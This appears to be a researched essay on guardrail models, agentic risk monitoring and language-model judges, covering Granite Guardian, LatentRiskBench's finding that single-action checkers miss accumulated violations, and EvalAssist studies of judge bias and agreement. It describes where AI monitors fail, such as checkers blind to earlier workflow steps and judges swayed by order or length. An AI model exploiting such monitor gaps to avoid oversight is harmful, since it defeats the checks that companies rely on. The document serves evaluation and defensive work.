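Definitions are easy to get wrong. In *GraniteGuardian*, the guide to its software for running the model, Mozilla.ai tells users to phrase each criterion as a violation, because a "yes" counts as a failure. The criterion "the reply is polite" would therefore reject polite replies. Long policies are even harder to apply correctly. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations and an application's written rules, and asked which rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the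 15 models tested, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of the simplest cases, but in only 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, as company policies usually do. Naming every broken rule is harder than answering yes or no about one definition, and newer models may do better. Still, a company would be wise to split its policy into short definitions and run each one separately, although each extra check adds cost and another chance of a false alarm.

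The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the internet provider's support staff read every draft anyway, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of their time. If the software blocks a customer's message, the customer may give up and call instead. The provider might reasonably choose a low threshold for drafts and a high one for customers' messages.

IBM warns that custom definitions need testing and that it has trained and tested the models only in English, despite the GuardBench results. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a random test sample of 500 will contain about five harmful ones, too few to estimate recall, so the company would have to search its records for more or write some. IBM intends the main models for uses such as monitoring and spot checks. Where cost or delay matters more, it suggests a far smaller model that detects only hate, abuse and profanity.

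Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't fully take context into account. Whether a text is harmful can depend on who wrote it and why. One of their own examples of a harmful prompt is "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" A thief might ask this, but so might a customer who has forgotten the code to their own phone, and a phone company's support desk would hear it often. The company knows which customers have proved who they are, but the guardrail model can't use that information unless somebody builds it into the system.

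### Risks that build up over many steps

Missing context becomes a bigger problem when AI agents carry out long tasks. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that developers focus too much on individual models and so underestimate both the abilities and the risks of agents. Geyer is the last of the paper's 14 authors, all at IBM Research.

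They define a system as having "functional agency" if it can act toward a goal, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat acts but can't adapt. A language model has all three abilities to some degree, but its representation of outcomes consists of correlations. A group of such models could have more agency than any of its members. Tools let agents test their guesses against the world, and agents that share how confident they are can correct each other. If this is right, testing each model separately will miss some of what the whole system can do.

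This part of the argument rests largely on analogies with child development, neuroscience and human groups. The paper reports no experiments, and it presents some of the mechanisms as possibilities for future systems. But two of the practical concerns it raises don't depend on the analogies. When one agent breaks up a task and sets goals for another, the person's original instruction constrains each further step less. And many low-risk decisions can add up to a large risk.

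The second worry also applies to guardrail models, though Miehling and colleagues don't discuss them. Suppose the internet provider's assistant can give customers a credit of up to $20 without approval, and one customer asks for a credit every day for two months. Each message is polite, and each function call is correct and within the limit. A guardrail model that checks one exchange at a time would find nothing to flag. A running total of each customer's credits would catch the problem without AI.

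*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of risk on 100 office workflows, each paired with a harmless version that ended in the same action. For example, sending a draft advertisement to an outside marketing platform is fine unless the draft picked up internal pricing information in an earlier step. A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A checker that was also given the earlier steps and records such as approvals, and used them to work out the state of the workflow, caught 96%.

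The 9% is low largely because the team chose violations that no single action would reveal. I find it more informative that a rule-based checker that could read the earlier steps, but didn't infer their implications for company policy, still missed 92%. The main comparison doesn't include Granite Guardian, but Llama Guard 3, a similar kind of model, stopped none of these violations.

For a company, this means tracking approvals, sensitive data and running totals, and giving that information to whatever does the checking. Granite Guardian might be able to use a summary of it with a custom definition, but the company would have to test that. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* likewise advises companies to plan risk detection for the whole system instead of adding it after deployment.

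Miehling and colleagues also consider who should make which decisions. They borrow from contract economics the idea that no contract can cover every situation, so the parties need to settle who decides the rest. They would have agents make urgent local decisions and routine ones with clear measures and limited risk. People would decide long-term strategy, new questions of value, and matters with serious or irreversible safety risks. An uncertain agent could hand a decision to a person early enough for that person to understand it.

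This is more specific than the principle that AI should augment people, which appears in the 2023 IBM position paper Geyer worked on. Both are joint positions, and Geyer may not agree with every line of a paper he signed with 13 colleagues. He seems to have given few public talks or interviews about his own views on governing AI.

The proposal also depends on people examining the decisions they receive, which the European bank's money-laundering analysts soon stopped doing.

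## Can a language model judge another model's output, and how do people steer it?

Granite Guardian checks for risks, but a harmless reply can still be rude, incomplete or far too long. To catch such faults, a company can describe the quality it wants in a written criterion and have a general-purpose language model judge each reply by it. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because they are weak predictors of how a model will do on a company's own tasks. A model judge doesn't need a set of correct answers to compare with, and people without technical training can understand a criterion in plain English.

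The evidence that such judges are good enough is mixed. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, and another, by Doddapaneni and colleagues, in which they missed deliberate drops in quality in half the cases. The paper concludes that a company can't rely on a judge without further checks.

EvalAssist is IBM's tool for some of those checks. Its design draws on a 2024 study in which Qian Pan, Geyer and six colleagues examined what practitioners want from a model judge. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper on the tool with Geyer as last author, reports that those practitioners wanted to try a judge on part of their data before paying to run it on everything. They also knew that judges can be biased and wanted the software to show them when this happened.

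### How EvalAssist works

Suppose the internet provider wants to know whether its assistant's drafts are polite. An employee writes the criterion as a question, "Is the reply polite to the customer?", and describes what "Yes" and "No" mean. The employee pastes in a few drafts, marks the verdict they expect for each, and chooses a language model as the judge. EvalAssist shows the judge's verdicts next to the expected ones, with an explanation for each. If they differ, the employee can revise the criterion and run the evaluation again. Once satisfied, the employee exports the criterion in a notebook, a file of ready-made code that applies it to all the drafts.

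*Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a useful revision to a criterion. An engineer wants to stop a support chatbot from sending toxic replies. His first criterion flags replies that only repeat a customer's angry words to sound sympathetic, so he rewrites it to allow them.

The judge works in several steps:

1. It writes a free-form assessment of the reply against the criterion.
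2. EvalAssist asks it for a final choice. The tool compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each option and takes the most probable one, so the judge can't give an answer that isn't on the list.
3. The judge condenses its assessment into a short summary, which the user sees as the explanation.
4. EvalAssist repeats the judgment with the options in a different order. If the verdict changes, the tool reports positional bias in red.

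Models trained specifically as judges, such as Granite Guardian, need only a single prompt.

The explanation summarizes what the judge wrote before it chose, but this doesn't prove that it chose for those reasons. The second run catches only verdicts that depend on order, so a judge that is wrong both times still passes the check.

By April 2025, more than 700 people at IBM had used EvalAssist. The judging code was already public in an evaluation library called Unitxt, and the team was preparing to release the interface. By November 2025, the whole tool was open source.

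### Marking outputs one at a time or in pairs

So far the employee has used direct assessment, in which the judge evaluates each output alone and picks an option from a rubric. EvalAssist also offers pairwise comparison, in which the judge compares two outputs at a time and picks the better one. The tool then ranks the outputs by how often they win. The user only has to describe what "better" means, without defining any options.

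Direct assessment and pairwise comparison can give very different judgments of the same text. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with four summaries of a news article about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. In direct assessment, the judge rejected all four. It described the second as "lacking accuracy, clarity, and coherence" and as copying the article's opening paragraphs. In pairwise comparison, the same summary won all three of its comparisons, and the judge cited its accuracy and clarity as strengths. These verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, since the best of four bad summaries is still bad, but a team that saw only the ranking might well use a summary that direct assessment had rejected.

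The number of judgments in pairwise comparison also grows quickly. N outputs form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 4 outputs need 6 comparisons and 100 outputs need 4,950. Direct assessment of 100 outputs takes 100 judgments. Checking for positional bias doubles the number of judgments for both methods. The provider could use pairwise comparison to choose among four versions of a prompt, but it would be a poor way to check a day's worth of drafts.

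### What practitioners did with it

To see how people use the two methods, Ashktorab and colleagues recruited 15 IBM employees who had evaluated models before. Each completed three tasks twice, once with each method. They judged summaries of an article, answers from a human resources chatbot, and emails inviting staff to an office Christmas party. They could run as many evaluations as they liked and stopped when they were happy with their criterion.

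Participants ran 131 evaluations over 90 tasks, significantly more of them with direct assessment (p = .003). They averaged about 1.8 per task with direct assessment and 1.1 with pairwise comparison, so people who compared pairs usually accepted the first result. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that direct assessment gave people a greater sense of control and kept them engaged. It may also just have given them more to adjust, because a rubric has options to define and a pairwise criterion does not.

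Participants also found the explanations more helpful in direct assessment (p = .014). This may reflect the interface more than the method, because in pairwise comparison they had to click to open the explanations and then read one for every comparison. Trust in the judge did not differ significantly between the methods. Seven people preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four wanted both or said it depended on the task. One participant who preferred direct assessment pointed out that a ranking orders outputs even when all of them are bad, while another, who preferred pairwise comparison, said the "goodness" of a summary was too abstract for a rubric.

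Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people more under direct assessment, but the only difference in agreement they report is between tasks, and it was marginal (p = .08).

Positional bias appeared in 35% of the evaluations. Each evaluation covered several outputs, so the share of individual verdicts that depended on order was probably lower. Some participants responded to the warning by simplifying the wording of their criteria. This seems sensible, but nobody tested whether the simpler criteria gave better verdicts.

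Participants who had to judge whether the party emails were inclusive defined the word differently. Some required an email to mention many holidays, such as Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali. Others required it to mention no particular culture or religion. One took inclusiveness to be about money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within $40. One of the emails announced a "Multicultural Holiday Celebration" with Christmas trees, menorahs and Diwali lamps, and limited gifts to $20. A judge that applied each criterion correctly would pass this email on the first and third and fail it on the second.

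Other participants wrote only that the email should be inclusive, leaving the judge to decide what "inclusive" meant. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that everyone with a stake in the result, including the people who will use the system, agree on the meaning first. A company can't settle a disagreement over meaning by choosing a better judge. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025), including Geyer, describe in *MetricMate* a tool that generates criteria for people to work from. They note that users often struggle to state clear criteria and that users' preferences change over time.

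Participants sometimes failed to steer the judge even when they knew what they wanted. One complained that it "was opinionated on the way to evaluate" and ignored their criterion. Others wrote instructions that conflicted with the evaluation method. For example, some told the judge to review each summary independently when the method was pairwise comparison. They were unlikely to notice the conflict because they couldn't see the prompt that EvalAssist added around their instructions.

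### Agreement without accuracy

In EvalAssist, agreement between the expected verdict and the judge's verdict counts as a sign of progress. Rewriting a vague criterion can raise this agreement, but so can changes that don't improve the judge.

Some participants changed their own expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. This is sometimes right. One participant said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had and had shown them what they missed by reading hastily. But a fluent explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct verdict, much as an AI suggestion misled one participant in the human resources experiment. The screen shows the same agreement between the person and the judge in both cases.

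Participants also switched judges, which made up 18% of the changes in direct assessment. The most common change, at 37%, was to make the criterion more specific. Ashktorab and colleagues found that this often went too far, producing criteria that suited the summaries of one article but would reject good summaries of any other. For example, one participant's criterion for judging four summaries required a description of the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date.

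The study had no independent measure of whether the judge was right, so it can't show how often agreement was misleading. It was also small, drew on a single company, and recruited partly among people who had already used EvalAssist. Many of its findings rest on participants' own ratings. The judges were Mixtral, two Llama 3 models and Prometheus, all now old, so the 35% figure for positional bias is weak evidence about current models. The disagreement over "inclusive" came from the people, so a newer judge wouldn't remove it.

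### Test cases written by a model

People who have seen many examples are less likely to write a criterion that fits only one. Companies often lack suitable examples or can't use the ones they have because of privacy rules, so IBM added a feature to EvalAssist that has a language model write test cases.

Users choose a subject area, a persona such as an angry customer, a length, and how many examples to produce for each option. They can also ask for borderline cases. For these, the model first writes a hidden definition of a case that falls between the options, then writes text to fit it. Users can highlight part of any test case and have the model rephrase, expand, shorten or replace it.

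The five practitioners the team interviewed beforehand had doubts about the idea. One called synthetic data a "copy of a copy", in which each step may add to the bias. Others worried about circular testing, in which models in effect evaluate their own output. Santillán Cooper and colleagues advise using one model to write the test cases and a different one to judge them.

The results also need checking. In one of their examples, the model DeepSeek V3 received a prompt for a toxic reply to a customer who wanted to update their billing details. It wrote that the process can feel "a bit cumbersome" and that the system might be "a little finicky", which hardly anyone would call toxic. Someone who assumed that the text matched the request would mistake the judge's correct verdict for an error.

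*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the feature with 24 practitioners from one company. Geyer is the last of the paper's eight authors. Each participant wrote two criteria, one for bias in news sentences and one for politeness in requests, and used the feature for only one of them. Without it, participants could write their own test cases or take them from ten real examples.

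Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the feature, mostly for its speed and variety. Participants used an average of 9.1 test cases with it, compared with 5.2 without it, and the cases were about twice as long. They reported no significant difference in workload. They were also less likely to write overly narrow criteria. Only one person tied a criterion to a specific example or subject area with the feature, compared with six without it.

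Before the session, each participant had also judged 20 texts for bias and 20 for politeness. Do and colleagues ran the judge on these texts with the final criteria and compared its verdicts with the participants'.

| How often the judge agreed with the participant | With synthetic test cases | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| On the test cases used to write the criterion | 85% | 89% |
| On texts the participant had judged beforehand | 57% | 59% |

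Neither difference between the two columns was significant. Do and colleagues conclude that synthetic test cases work as well as handmade ones, though 24 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference. The drop from the first row to the second matters much more. Random guessing would get 50% on the bias task, which had two options, and 33% on the politeness task, which had three. 57% is better than guessing, but not by enough to let the judge work unsupervised. Participants were unaware of the problem and typically rated their satisfaction with their final criteria at least 4 out of 5.

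The judge's errors may not explain all of the disagreement. People often revise their criteria as they grade examples, which Shreya Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. A participant might have judged a sentence biased before the session and changed their mind by the end, and the comparison can't distinguish this from an error by the judge. The tasks were also subjective by design, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was far from the best model available even then. The same model wrote the synthetic test cases, despite the advice to use separate models for writing and judging, but agreement on those cases was no higher than on the handmade ones.

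Even so, an EvalAssist user sees only the first row. To get something like the second row, the internet provider could have its support staff judge a hundred drafts before anyone writes a criterion, and keep those drafts out of the tool until the criterion is finished. The staff could then judge some of the drafts again, which would show how much their own standards had changed.

### Faults in the judges

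Irrelevant details other than order can also sway a judge. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), Ye, Wang and colleagues identify 12 potential biases in model judges and present CALM, a method for measuring them. Geyer is eighth of the 12 authors, most of whom work at universities. CALM automatically alters the material a judge sees in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, then checks whether the verdict changes. Even the best models reached a robustness rate of only 0.86, where 1 would mean that the alterations never changed a verdict. The models did well overall, but significant biases remained on certain tasks.

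Two well-known biases are a preference for longer answers and a preference for text from the judge's own family of models. EvalAssist's order check can't detect either. If the provider chose among prompts using a judge that favors longer answers, its replies would gradually get longer and its scores would rise. Letting users pick a judge from a different family helps with the second bias. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers a more general remedy, a statistical model that estimates such biases and corrects for them in the same analysis that addresses the researchers' main question.

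A judge can also give a certainty estimate with each verdict. In *EvalAssist*, a shorter paper on the tool, Desmond, Ashktorab, Geyer and colleagues list certainty estimation among its features. A company could send the least certain verdicts to a person and accept the rest, which would save a lot of reading. As with Granite Guardian's scores, the company would first have to check how well confidence matches accuracy, because confident mistakes would go unreviewed.

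Newer models make better judges, but they still fall short of experts. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving user interfaces. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5.4 at first approved far too many suggestions, with a false positive rate of 43%, and its kappa with the majority of human judges was 0.40. Adding one sentence that told it to be more conservative raised kappa to 0.48. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.591.

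The human experts' average agreement with one another was 0.724. The researchers treat that figure as the ceiling and report that GPT-5.5 reached 82% of it. This percentage is probably generous, because they compared the model with a majority vote, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. An expert compared with the majority of the others might well have scored above 0.724, which would leave the model further behind.
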